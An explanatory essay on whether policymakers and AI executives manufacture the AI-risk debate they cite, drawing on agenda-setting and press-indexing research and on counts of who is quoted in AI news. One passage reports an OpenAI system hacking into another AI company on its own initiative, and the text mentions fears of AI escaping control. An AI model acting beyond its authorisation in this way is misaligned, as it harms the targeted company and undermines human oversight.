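# Do policymakers and AI executives create the AI risk debate they later cite?

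## How officials and executives can create the AI risk debate they cite

The AI risk debate is the public argument over whether advanced AI systems could cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, and what governments should do about it. Some of its best-known participants run the companies that build these systems, and others hold public office. Officials then cite the debate as a reason to act, which raises the question of how much of it they and the executives created.

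On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared in one sentence that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the sentence to the European Parliament in the *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*.

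Von der Leyen quoted the statement word for word. She accurately presented it as a warning from "AI developers, academics and experts" and made no claim about what the public wanted. Her quotation does not show that the statement changed European policy. Moments later she reminded Parliament that she had pledged AI legislation in her Political Guidelines, the programme on which she took office in 2019, and that the Commission had already put forward its AI Act. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), published the day the statement was released, described the European rules as due to come into force by 2026. It also reported that the organisers timed the release to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, where politicians expected to talk about regulating AI.

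It is harder to tell whether the statement prompted von der Leyen's call, in the same speech, for a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, or merely helped her to present the idea. *La Presidente von der Leyen e il "rischio di estinzione da IA"*, a post to an Italian mailing list, calls the speech a textbook case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. The quotation alone doesn't show this. One would also have to show that the companies gained something from it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had recently threatened to leave Europe over the rules von der Leyen was defending, though he later softened the threat.

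Elites are officials, legislators, company executives and prominent experts, whose positions give their words a direct route into news or policy. They do not always agree. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk were all asking for more government oversight, while President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy". Elite-led discourse is public debate that elites start or sustain through their statements and actions. The organisers of the 2023 statement openly tried to produce such debate. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post published on the day of release, they hoped to bring the risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people treat as respectable. Discourse-led policy is policy that would have been different, or come later, without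 public debate arising outside the group that made it. Policy can be discourse-led even when the discourse is elite-led, as when executives start a debate that pushes a reluctant legislature to pass a law.

Agenda-setting means influencing which subjects get attention, rather than which opinion about them wins. Political scientists distinguish the public agenda, the issues citizens and the press are paying attention to, from the formal agenda, the issues decision makers have taken up. Most of the dispute over AI is about which agenda influences the other.

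### Four causal patterns

*Agenda Building as a Comparative Political Process* (Cobb, Ross and Ross, 1976) gives the classic account of how an issue moves between the public agenda and the formal agenda. In its "outside initiative" model, a group with little access to decision makers must spread its issue to the public before it can hope to reach the formal agenda. Debate changes policy in this model, so someone who saw only the dates of articles and laws would see articles build up for months or years before a law.

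In their "mobilization" model, by contrast, political leaders put an issue on the formal agenda themselves and then take it to the public, because they need support to carry the policy out. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect (a policy effort) produces the supposed cause (the debate that seems to have prompted it). The press makes this easier if, as the theory of indexing holds, news reflects the range of views that officials voice. Publication dates usually do not reveal that the policy effort came first. The leaders' decision may be a drafting instruction or a contract for a report, which attracts no coverage, while the law is the last and most visible step. An observer who compares a list of articles with a list of laws therefore again sees the articles first.

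Debate and policy can also influence each other. In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios of fears that the companies could not safely release their most powerful models. Axios published the story, senators called for new restrictions, and another Axios article, *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026), covered the senators' reaction, all within a few days. Over a longer period, bursts of coverage and official activity would alternate, and which appeared to come first would depend on when the observer started counting. Cobb, Ross and Ross allow for such loops. In their account, once national leaders have brought an issue to the public, the public may press lower levels of government on it.

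Finally, the same event may cause both press coverage and official action. ABC News reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026 after one of its systems hacked into another AI company on its own. An incident like that leads to both even if no senator reads the articles and no reporter calls a senator. The release of a new model can do the same, and ChatGPT's release probably caused much of the coverage and official action in 2023. Because newspapers publish within hours and legislatures take months to act, the articles come first in these cases too.

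All four patterns can therefore look the same, with a rise in coverage followed by a law. Dates can support the Otago Daily Times headline *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of human extinction* (2026), because "after" gives only the order of events, but most readers will take it to mean that the warning caused the lawmakers to act.

Whether the extinction statement could have influenced EU policy depends on which decision we date the policy from. The statement came too late to influence von der Leyen's 2019 pledge or the Commission's proposal. But it came before the AI Act was adopted, and von der Leyen was still urging Parliament and the member states to pass the Act in September 2023. Dates are most useful for ruling out causes, since a debate cannot have caused an earlier decision unless the decision makers saw the debate coming. The steps within a pattern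 also may not happen in order. Cobb, Ross and Ross warn that their stages are "analytic and not necessarily temporal", because outsiders may try to reach decision makers before they have won over the public.

Another model in the 1976 paper, "inside access", describes policy made without debate. Leaders or people close to them place an issue directly on the formal agenda and would rather the public stayed out of it. Because hardly any articles appear before the law, studies that look for policy influence by counting news stories will tend to miss such cases.

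### Circular citation

Circular citation occurs when a person or group cites a source as independent support even though it traces back to them. A news report is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. A newspaper that prints an official's claim unchecked would have printed it either way, so the article adds no evidence beyond the official's own word. A reporter who tests the claim against other sources does add evidence, even if the official prompted the story.

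In the strict sense, creating the debate one cites means citing coverage that one caused. The best-known near example is from outside AI. On 8 September 2002 the *New York Times* reported, citing Bush administration officials, that Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminum tubes, which the officials believed were for enriching uranium. That same morning Vice President Dick Cheney mentioned the tubes on NBC's Meet the Press (2002) and attributed the information to the *Times*. Loewenstein's *Dick Cheney is back to his old tricks* sets the two passages side by side. The *Times* reporters identified their sources only as "officials", so Cheney may have been citing a report that he or his staff had prompted, or one that came from elsewhere in the administration.

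That weaker form, in which one part of government cites what another part wrote or commissioned, is common and often harmless. British prime minister Rishi Sunak did this openly in October 2023, when he announced in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that his government was publishing its own analysis of AI risks, with an assessment by the intelligence services. He said that the reports gave "a stark warning" and called the work "our analysis", so listeners could discount it as they saw fit. The practice becomes a problem when a government presents work it commissioned as the finding of outsiders.

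Sunak went on to quote the extinction statement, and argued that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of the risks. Officials and executives have different jobs and partly opposed interests, so an official who cites executives is being circular only if he first prompted them to speak. There can still be reasons to object, since a government that learns about a technology mainly from the firms selling it may learn what suits them, but that is dependence, or in bad cases capture, rather than circularity. Sunak also told his audience that some experts think loss of control will never happen, and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He used the warnings to justify a new AI Safety Institute and an international summit, not a law.

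Critics of AI policy tend to call all of this circular. The description fully fits only when people cite coverage they caused, which is also the hardest case to document because it requires knowing who spoke to the reporter.

### Expert warning and public demand

How officials use a citation in an argument matters as much as its source. They can cite the debate as an expert warning, to argue that people who understand the technology are worried. They can also cite it as public demand. Public demand means what citizens want from government and would act on, which is different from news coverage, expert warnings or a single poll answer.

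Both uses appear in the article by Mills. Senator Mark Kelly argued that "the people inside AI companies are sounding the alarm", which is an appeal to expertise. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a possible presidential candidate, said that voters hate the technology because they fear losing control, which is an appeal to demand. Senator Brian Schatz called the alarm "nearly universal" without specifying among whom, and remarks like that can be read as either appeal. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement, made both appeals in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The release announced a warning from top scientists and added that it "affirms growing public sentiment", citing a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future.

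The suspicion that elites manufacture the debate bites on the appeal to demand. Sociologists were already arguing in the 1980s that officials often manufacture public opinion to justify what they have decided to do. An expert warning is supposed to come from experts, so finding out that it did is no discovery. If an official claims that the people are calling for a law, however, and the people are repeating what the official told them last month, the official has one reason and is presenting it as two. (The people may still mean it. A wish that somebody prompted is a real wish, and an elected government may have to answer to it.)

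Senator Bernie Sanders comes close to the strict kind of circularity. He spent the autumn of 2026 briefing fellow senators on AI and calling for a pause in its development. After the midterm elections, he urged Congress to act and pointed out that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country", as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Sanders had helped to make it one, but so had many candidates, companies and events he did not control, and his share of the influence is unknown. Newsweek also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. That support is far too broad to be the work of one senator, but also too vague to favour any particular bill.

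No one seems to have counted how often officials appeal to public demand when discussing AI policy. The closest comparison is a study of American pensions. In *Invoking Public Opinion*, Cook, Barabas and Page examined how presidents and congressional witnesses invoked the public's views on Social Security. Most of the claims were general and referred to no actual distribution of opinion, and speakers were less likely to support these with evidence than they were their specific claims. If AI policy resembles pensions, appeals to public demand will be frequent and loosely supported. The two most prominent uses of the 2023 statement do not fit that expectation, because von der Leyen and Sunak both cited only experts. Sunak also told the public that this was not a risk to be losing sleep over, which a politician trying to create demand would be unlikely to say.

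### Origin, truth and sincerity

Even if every alarming article about AI went back to a handful of executives, the alarm might still be justified. Whether AI could escape human control depends on the systems and on how people build and use them, and a chief executive with a financial interest in AI may be right about it. The executives may also sincerely believe what they say, even if they are mistaken or well paid.

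Critics have disputed the motives behind AI risk warnings from the start. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) reported the writer Alex Kantrowitz's speculation that the media campaign might be linked to executives' calls for regulation, and added that Facebook had once asked for rules in order to have a say in them. Brian Merchant, a columnist at the paper, had argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing. By October 2026, a critic was complaining instead that the warnings conflicted with a company's sales pitch. Stan (2026), in *Panic-inducing*, reports a letter in which Senator Bernie Moreno asked Amodei how he could invite Americans to invest in Anthropic while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction. Moreno found the two so hard to reconcile that he accused Amodei of an instinct "to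 wreak havoc" on public discussion. If critics can fit a suspected motive to anything an executive says, that motive is weak evidence about any particular statement.

Whether people give something up to issue a warning is somewhat better evidence of their sincerity. Hinton left Google in 2023, saying that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers, and the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Many signatories of the 2023 statement were professors with no AI company to promote. This doesn't show that the warnings are true, but it counts against the idea that they were all advertising.

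The origin of a technical claim matters when people cannot check it themselves. Most citizens and legislators are in that position and have to rely on testimony, so the number of independent sources is important. Ten articles that rest on one executive's remark should persuade a legislator about as much as the remark alone.

### Credit and blame for a law

Who deserves credit or blame for a law depends on whether public debate led to it or officials had already decided on it. Campaigners who believe that publicity produced the law will spend their next budget on publicity. If officials had decided first, the campaigners would have done better to seek meetings with them, and opponents who blame a media panic are putting too little blame on those officials.

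Headlines tend to attribute policy to public debate too quickly. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, covered an effort by Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to get a vote on their AI bill. Because the senators already had a bill, panic, if it made a difference, probably affected the chance and timing of a vote much more than what they wanted. A change in timing is enough to make a policy discourse-led under the definition above, but it is a smaller effect than "sparks" suggests.

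Elite warnings also fail. A bipartisan Senate working group recommended in 2024 that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and building safeguards around it, but little came of the recommendation, according to ABC News. Senator Mark Warner told the network's reporters that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment", which implies that action depends on a common cause, such as a crisis, more than on debate or leadership. A researcher who starts with enacted laws and looks for the warnings that preceded them will miss the working group's report and overestimate how often such warnings work.

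## Indexing theory and its rivals

If elites created the AI risk debate, they did so largely through reporters. Indexing is the best-known theory of how officials shape the news. The political scientist Lance Bennett proposed in *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990) that journalists adjust the range of opinion in news and editorials to the "range of views expressed in mainstream government debate". In his theory, when officials agree, critics outside government drop out of the news, however numerous they are.

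Bennett started from the view, already accepted by scholars, that American reporters get most of their news from government officials. Reporters have space to fill every day, and officials give them a steady supply of cheap, well-prepared material. Editors must then decide which opinions on that material deserve space, and they need a rule they can defend to owners and readers. Official debate provides one because voters elected many of these officials, so a balance among them can pass for a balance among citizens.

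Bennett thought journalists follow the rule without writing it down or thinking of it as deference. He once challenged the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw about El Salvador, which most American media had virtually dropped after Congress reached a consensus on policy there in 1984. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent.

People outside government, such as interest groups, academics and protesters, get a respectful hearing when some officials already share their view. Otherwise they tend to appear in stories about disruption or arrests, which make them look bad. Journalists look to officials with enough power to affect the outcome, so a lone extremist in Congress does not widen the debate. Bennett allowed for exceptions during elections, when the press reports polls on its own initiative, and when official opinion is in disarray. He expected indexing to work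 most consistently in military decisions, foreign affairs, trade and macroeconomic policy.

### The contra test

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration wanted Congress to fund the contras, rebels who were fighting the Sandinista government of Nicaragua. A majority in the House of Representatives resisted for three years, then gave way in 1986 after the White House ran a campaign accusing vulnerable members of being soft on communism. Public opposition averaged almost 60 percent in the Harris poll and stayed steady while Congress changed course, which makes the case a good test.

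Bennett's coders read summaries of 2,148 *New York Times* articles and editorials from January 1983 to October 1986, and recorded each opinion on contra policy, who voiced it and which side it took. They found 1,177 opinions, 889 of them in news stories. American officials voiced 604 of the opinions in news stories. Americans outside government voiced 139, and many of these came from candidates in the 1984 presidential primaries. News stories referred to polls only 30 times, and half of those references came in the first year, when the public was most confused about who was fighting whom.

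Bennett then divided the years into 17 periods, most of them ending with a vote or other action in Congress. He compared congressional opposition, as reported in the news pages, with opposition on the opinion pages. The correlation was .63 on one measure and .76 on another, where 1 is a perfect correlation. After the pressure campaign, congressional opposition fell from 19 to 5 percent of all opinions in the paper, and opposition on the opinion pages fell to the bottom of its earlier range. Three regular columnists attacked the contra war throughout, so the decline came from unsigned editorials and invited articles.

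The .76 is less impressive than it looks because Bennett calculated both figures as shares of the same total. A burst of statements from the administration would have lowered both even if nobody in Congress or at the *Times* had changed their mind. The .63 is also imprecise. It is based on 17 periods, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about .2 to .85, and Bennett advised against relying on the statistics. The collapse of 1986 is more persuasive, although it is a single episode.

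Public opposition to contra aid was stable, but the coverage hid it. A legislator who relied on the *Times* to learn what voters thought in the summer of 1986 would have concluded that they accepted the aid. This case does not fit the usual suspicion that officials use the press to manufacture public demand. If indexing is right, coverage is poor evidence of what the public wants, whether it suggests that people are alarmed or content.

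### A retest on 35 crises, and seven more

Bennett had measured congressional opinion from the *Times* itself, so the same correlation would have appeared if the newspaper had misreported Congress to suit its own views. In *Government's Little Helper* (1999), an extended version of a 1995 paper, Zaller and Chiu avoided this problem by measuring opinion from votes and from speeches in the Congressional Record. They took 39 foreign policy crises between 1945 and 1991 from a textbook chronology and could measure congressional opinion in 35 of them. For each crisis, three students rated about 25 paragraphs from *Time* and *Newsweek* by whether each would make an ordinary reader more or less inclined to favour military force.

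The correlation between Congress and the magazines was again .63, or about .70 after Zaller and Chiu restricted the sample to the best-measured cases and corrected for inconsistency among the raters. They had not set out to study the amount of coverage, but they noticed that it was small for two events that drew no speeches in Congress, the Soviet takeover of Poland in 1945 and President Kennedy's dispatch of military advisers to Vietnam in 1961. The main coverage they could find in the two magazines came to six paragraphs on Poland and ten on Vietnam. They suggested that the press may index the amount of its coverage as well as its slant.

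Seven crises from the 1990s then badly weakened the result, because the slope relating coverage to congressional opinion was only about a fifth as steep as before. Looking back over all the cases, Zaller and Chiu found that the link had always been weak when the adversary was not communist. In 1994, for example, 81 percent of speeches in Congress opposed military action against Haiti, but the magazines moderately favoured it.

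To explain the earlier pattern, Zaller and Chiu draw on the journalist David Halberstam, who described Vietnam-era correspondents as uncertain, afraid of opposing the president and without expertise of their own. They suspect that after the Cold War reporters felt freer to consult aid workers, diplomats and other experts. Reporters who cover AI may also lack expertise, since few can judge for themselves whether a model might escape its developers' control, but they have less reason to fear opposing the president. The weaker relationship of the 1990s is therefore a better starting point for applying indexing to AI than .63.

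### Politicians who follow the press

Zaller and Chiu acknowledged that their correlation fits "reverse indexing", in which members of Congress follow the press, just as well as it fits the view that the press follows Congress. A politician who mainly wants to be re-elected may treat coverage as a rough guide to public opinion and adopt its slant. Or the press and Congress may react in the same way to the same event. For example, reporters and legislators needed no cue from each other to be angry when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

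Zaller and Chiu tried to separate these possibilities. Under reverse indexing, cautious politicians who take their line from the press should avoid giving speeches and reveal a position only when a vote forces them to, so press coverage should be linked more strongly to votes than to speeches. The link was slightly weaker for votes, but the difference was well within chance. To test whether reporters and politicians were reacting alike because they shared a culture, Zaller and Chiu looked separately at cases in which American culture offered no obvious answer, such as President Truman's firing of General MacArthur, and found almost the same relationship. These results count a little against the rival explanations. Zaller and Chiu did not regard their tests of reverse indexing as definitive, and they relied on earlier qualitative research in concluding that reporters mostly follow politicians.

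Presidents also help decide what becomes a crisis. A president who expects hostile coverage may leave an incident alone, which then never enters a list of crises. Zaller and Chiu speculate that Lyndon Johnson played down North Korea's seizure of the USS *Pueblo* in 1968 for this reason. This is a form of anticipation, in which an effect appears before its visible cause because people expected it. The press would have influenced policy without publishing anything, and a researcher would find only the cases in which it seemed to go along with the president. The same could happen with AI if ministers quietly drop bills that they expect newspapers to attack.

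In *When the Press Fails*, a book on the press and the Iraq war, Bennett, Lawrence and Livingston (2007) are less cautious about the 1945–91 results. They note that the correlation was similarly strong across periods, regions and types of conflict, and take this to suggest that causality runs "from government cues to press narratives". But if politicians followed the press everywhere, the correlation would also be similar everywhere.

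### Libya and the Gulf

Indexing can mean two different things. Suppose that 80 percent of official statements in a crisis favour bombing and 20 percent favour sanctions. Under a proportional standard, the news should contain roughly the same mix. Under a parametric standard, official debate sets only the range of options, so bombing and sanctions both appear as serious options, but reporters may give each any amount of space. A newspaper that divided its space evenly between the two would violate the proportional standard but satisfy the parametric one.

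In *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, Althaus, Edy, Entman and colleagues (1996) tested these standards on *New York Times* coverage of the 1985–86 crisis between the United States and Libya, which ended in an American bombing raid. The coverage did not match official debate. Reporters played down some American elites, overemphasised others, and seem to have gone to foreign sources for opinions against the dominant policy. According to Zaller and Chiu, who describe an earlier version of the study, the *Times* neglected options that had support in Congress if the administration did not take those options seriously. It gave disproportionate attention to any talk of the War Powers Act, a law that Congress might have used to restrain the president. It also gave foreign governments, which could obstruct the operation, much more attention than it gave Congress.

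Zaller and Chiu call this pattern "power indexing", in which reporters favour people in proportion to their ability to affect what happens next. They contrast it with "source indexing", in which reporters talk to people who know about a subject and report what they hear. Either could make coverage correlate with congressional opinion, but the two would lead to different coverage when the best-informed people have no power.

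The strongest evidence against indexing comes from the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. In *When News Norms Collide, Follow the Lead*, Althaus (2003) examined the policy arguments on American evening news broadcasts after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Sources outside American government institutions produced far more criticism of American involvement than the debate among political leaders did. Critical coverage also did not tend to rise or fall with official criticism. Parametric indexing might be consistent with the amount of outside criticism if the outsiders raised only objections that some officials shared. That second finding is harder to reconcile with any version of the theory.

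Barbara Allen and colleagues report that, of 2,855 minutes of television coverage of the same crisis between 8 August and 3 January, only 29 showed popular opposition to the military build-up. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but both can be true because foreign leaders, retired generals and professors also stand outside the American government. Television may have shown plenty of criticism but very little from ordinary citizens. A study of AI news that puts everyone outside government into one category would miss this difference.

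### Events, cascades and mirrors

Sometimes an event gets into the news before officials can explain it. Bennett, Lawrence and Livingston accept that reporters showed unusual independence when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, because they could see the devastation for themselves. In Zaller and Chiu's figures, events also matter more than accounts of indexing usually suggest. Magazine coverage was far less hawkish during the Tet offensive in Vietnam in 1968 than after the Gulf of Tonkin incident in 1964. In their model, Congress accounts for about two-fifths of the expected change and the situation accounts for the rest, chiefly because Tet was a setback in a war already years old.

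After an event breaks into the news, officials often regain control of how it is reported. Photographs from the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq put the abuse of detainees in the news in 2004, but *When the Press Fails* describes how reporters then adopted the Bush administration's account of isolated misconduct by low-level soldiers. They used the word "torture" much more prominently once Senator John McCain had gathered enough votes to make the president accept a ban on it. A dramatic event can also strengthen one group of officials against another. *Reframing the Iraq War* compares *New York Times* coverage before and after the bombing of a major Shi'ite shrine in Iraq and documents a change in how reporters framed the conflict. They avoided the White House's preferred frame and amplified the military's, so the change depended on disagreement among officials as well as on the bombing.

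The political scientist Robert Entman tried to include influence in both directions in his model of "cascading activation". Sparrow (2004), reviewing Entman's *Projections of Power*, explains that frames (the aspects of a subject that a speaker selects and stresses) flow from the White House to other Washington elites, then to news organisations and finally to the public. But officials also adjust to actual or expected news coverage, and journalists to actual or expected public opinion. The model therefore allows for both reverse indexing and anticipation. It is also harder to refute, since almost any sequence of events fits unless the researcher specifies beforehand when influence should run upwards.

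Landis and Allen (2021), in *Cascading activation revisited*, tried to identify such conditions. They studied the German news programme *Tagesschau*, which faced complaints that it was reluctant to report the arrest of a refugee on suspicion of murdering a woman in December 2016. They placed 5,409 Facebook comments on a timeline with the editors' responses and other coverage to trace how audiences put pressure on the programme. They suggest that such pressure is more likely when the broadcaster is publicly funded and the subject has both domestic and international aspects, but one case cannot establish that. Handley, in *Cascading activation*, studied how the press framed Israel's part in the "war on terrorism" and found American news more hierarchical. Handley accepts that American allies had some influence, but concludes that the president was always better able to spread a frame.

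Indexing and cascades both concern who gets to interpret events. A simpler possibility is that newspapers report what governments do. In *Media Reflect! Policy, the Public, and the News*, Wlezien and Soroka (2023) studied American spending on defence, welfare and health from 1980 to 2018. They used software to count sentences about spending increases in 17 newspapers and subtracted the number about cuts. They compared the difference with budgets and with an annual survey on whether the government was spending too little or too much. Because the survey took place in March and Congress usually settled the budget in the autumn, they could also study the order of events within a year.

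Coverage late in the fiscal year reflected that year's budget decisions, and coverage early in the year reflected what the public had wanted the year before. Early coverage also predicted budget changes about as strongly as public preferences did, but this effect disappeared when Wlezien and Soroka used more recent coverage. They concluded that newspapers reflect policy and opinion more than they affect them. That seems right on balance, though the evidence that policy influences coverage was modest and significant only at the 10 percent level.

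They found that newspapers reflected public preferences on spending, whereas Bennett found that the *Times* largely ignored public preferences on the contras. The most likely explanation is the difference in subject. Welfare and health affect most readers directly, and Bennett himself expected news on "pocketbook" economics to include a wider range of voices than news on foreign affairs.

The mirror explanation is the least sinister form of reverse causation. Journalists write about an AI bill when a senator drafts it, a committee amends it and leaders schedule a vote. Coverage therefore grows in the months before the law passes, even if nobody set out to create a debate and no article changed a vote.

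### Four predictions for AI

Company executives are not officials, so under Bennett's hypothesis the news should include their opinions, like those of other outsiders, only when someone in government voices similar ones. Power indexing offers a reason to treat executives differently. Sam Altman can decide whether OpenAI releases a model, so his statements help reporters predict events, much as foreign governments' statements did during the Libya crisis. But applying the theory to executives goes well beyond the evidence for it, because every major test described here concerned governments.

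AI elites also disagree openly, as the chief executives and President Trump did over regulation in September 2026. Bennett, Lawrence and Livingston argue that indexing applies to domestic subjects too, and they contrast abortion with AIDS. Decades of conflict over abortion in American courts and legislatures produced news with many viewpoints. News about AIDS in the 1980s was narrow because the Reagan administration dominated official debate and treated the disease as a moral issue. The AI debate in 2026 looks more like the abortion debate. But a fully independent press would also print many viewpoints about AI, so we can't tell from a period of open conflict whether reporters are following elites. To test that, we need periods when leaders go quiet or agree.

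Four predictions follow, all about how elites influence the news. Even if all four came true, that would not show whether the news affects policy.

If indexing theory is right, coverage of AI risk should fall when officials and executives stop talking about it, even if the systems keep improving. A fair test would count speeches in legislative records and statements on company websites, because counting them in newspapers would repeat Bennett's mistake. It would also have to separate out weeks with a major incident or model release. If coverage continued through a long silence from both groups, events, audiences or reporters' own curiosity must be sustaining it. Tests of who moves first can help establish the timing, but only if the data include such silences.

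The range of opinion in news coverage should narrow when leaders agree. Suppose the White House and the largest AI companies settled on one set of safety rules, and Congress accepted it. Critics who thought the rules too weak and those who thought them unnecessary should both get less coverage, even if polls showed that many people agreed with them. Under proportional indexing, their share should shrink roughly in step with the number of officials on their side, but under parametric indexing they could keep a good deal of coverage as long as one powerful official still held their view.

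If indexing theory is right, reporters should cover a proposal mainly as protest until a powerful official sponsors it, and then as a policy option. A pause in AI development is a suitable case, because campaigners demanded one before Senator Bernie Sanders took up the idea. Researchers could compare articles from before and after he did, and record whether reporters examined how a pause would work or only described the people demanding it. If reporters took the idea seriously before any legislator did, either executives and famous scientists can also act as sponsors or indexing does not describe AI news very well.

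Finally, if power indexing is right, executives should get coverage according to what they control. An executive should attract more coverage when a release is pending, and should lose most of it after leaving the company, once the departure is no longer news. Under source indexing, reporters should keep calling, because the executive would know nearly as much about AI a month later. Geoffrey Hinton, who no longer works for an AI company, should get little coverage under power indexing but a lot under source indexing. Counts of who gets quoted in AI news can begin to settle which theory is right, provided that they separate executives from scientists and record what each could decide at the time.

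## Who gets quoted in AI news

American officials voiced about two-thirds of the opinions in the *New York Times* news stories on the contras that Bennett's coders read. In counts of AI news from Britain, the United States and Indonesia, by contrast, people from companies appear more than three times as often as people from government. This makes executives more likely than officials to have started the debates in which reporters quote them, but a count of quotes cannot show that they did.

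### How a source count works

A researcher first has to decide which articles count as AI news. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) used articles from July 2021 to June 2022 that a news database listed under artificial intelligence and that discussed it in the title or first paragraph. The sample contained 208 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, including 100 from the *Journal*. A business newspaper probably quotes more business people than most newspapers do, so the choice of outlets affects the results.

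Coders then read each article, note whom it quotes and assign each person to a group, such as company, university or government. This is hard when someone fits more than one group. Until 2023 Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google and was also a professor at the University of Toronto, so one coder might label him industry and another academic. Vicsek and colleagues put former company employees in a separate category. They also recorded whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, because a university engineer describing her own invention is hardly neutral.

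To check that the rules are clear, several coders classify the same articles separately. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of their agreement, is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If coders disagree on 10 percent of speakers and would disagree on 50 percent by chance, alpha is 1 − 0.1/0.5, or 0.8. The three coders in the American study generally scored above 0.8. A high alpha shows that the coders apply the rules in the same way, but they may still all put Hinton in the wrong group.

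The results also depend on whether researchers count articles or people. Vicsek and colleagues counted articles. Of the 208 in their study, 155 cited someone from a company, 134 an expert without a company tie, 35 a politician or official and 8 an activist. These figures add up to more than 208 because one article can cite several kinds of people. Other researchers count people and report each group's share of the total, which gives lower percentages for the same coverage.

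Finally, a careful source count records each article's peg, which is journalists' term for the event that gives them a reason to publish that day. The peg might be a product launch, a speech, a lawsuit or an accident. Many source counts leave it out.

### Company voices since 2018

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), the best-known count of sources in AI news, is now mainly of historical interest. It covered 760 articles published by six British news outlets over eight months. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements or initiatives. Industry supplied 33 percent of the unique sources, nearly twice as many as universities and six times as many as government. These findings support the title's description of British AI news at the time as industry-led.

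The Reuters Institute, which published the study, confused the units in its press release. *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* gives the 33 percent as the share of articles that relied on industry sources, rather than the share of sources that came from industry. On a loose reading, an article with one executive and four professors as sources would count as relying on industry sources, although industry supplied only a fifth of them.

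Industry's share is even larger in more recent counts. Tuasikal and Gunawan (2024) examined 777 articles published by five Indonesian news sites between January and June 2024 and found 1,025 sources, or about 1.3 per article. Business people made up 55.6 percent of the sources, government 16.4 percent and academics 13 percent. With so few sources, many articles must have quoted one person or nobody. This helps to explain why Tuasikal and Gunawan thought that promotional messages were passing as journalism, since a single-source article about a company gives readers only the company's view.

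*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) found that 67 percent of the people quoted in *New York Times* articles about AI in the first three months of 2024 worked in commercial technology. Barakat does not give the number of articles. One article covered a lawsuit by X, Elon Musk's social media company, against a group that researches online hate. That story has little to do with AI and would quote company sources anyway. Barakat also noticed that the *Times* called company insiders "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert", a difference that counting the people quoted would not show.

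In all of these figures, companies are quoted most and government far less. The figures come from different countries and outlets, so they don't show that industry's share has grown since 2018. Government's low share fits poorly with the original form of indexing, in which officials set the range of opinion, although most of the articles were about products on which there was no official debate to index.

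The American data also give weak support to source indexing over power indexing. Former company employees, who know the subject but no longer decide anything at the company, appeared in 32 of the 208 articles, almost as many as politicians and officials did. The support is weak because some of these people were in the news for their departure, such as Timnit Gebru, whom Google had dismissed from its AI ethics team.

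About half of the articles that cited someone from a company mainly stressed AI's benefits, and 30 percent mainly stressed its costs. Among articles that cited politicians or officials, 63 percent mainly stressed costs. When the only people cited had a stake in the product, 71 percent of articles stressed benefits, and Vicsek and colleagues found that the exceptions came from journalists who added their own criticism. So the high share of company sources in AI news is mostly evidence that companies promoted AI, rather than that executives spread alarm about it, at least for the period before ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023.

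Coverage of generative AI, which produces text and images, may differ. In *Framing Generative AI*, Lee and Park (2026) analysed whom the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* quoted, which effects of AI they discussed, and whom they held responsible for ethical problems. The newspapers discussed social and economic effects most often, and they placed responsibility on society more often than on individuals. It is useful to record whom a newspaper holds responsible separately from whom it quotes, because it can quote mostly executives and still leave readers thinking that government should act.

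### Professors with company ties

Some professors have ties to industry, which a count that separates companies from universities would miss. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* searched 114 news outlets from 1980 to September 2019 for the names of the 150 most cited academic AI researchers in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The 16 percent who had industry ties received 64.8 percent of the news mentions, but only 18.3 percent of the academic citations. In a statistical model, industry ties were associated with, on average, about 35 times as many mentions in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, though these estimates were very uncertain.

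Companies may help get their professors into the news. They have large press offices, and one British reporter estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. But companies also hire academics who are already famous, as the researchers acknowledged. The study also seems to have given each scholar one affiliation for all 39 years. If so, a 2005 interview with a professor counts as industry coverage if a technology company hired that professor in 2014. Both problems exaggerate the effect of company ties on coverage, and we can't tell from the published figures by how much.

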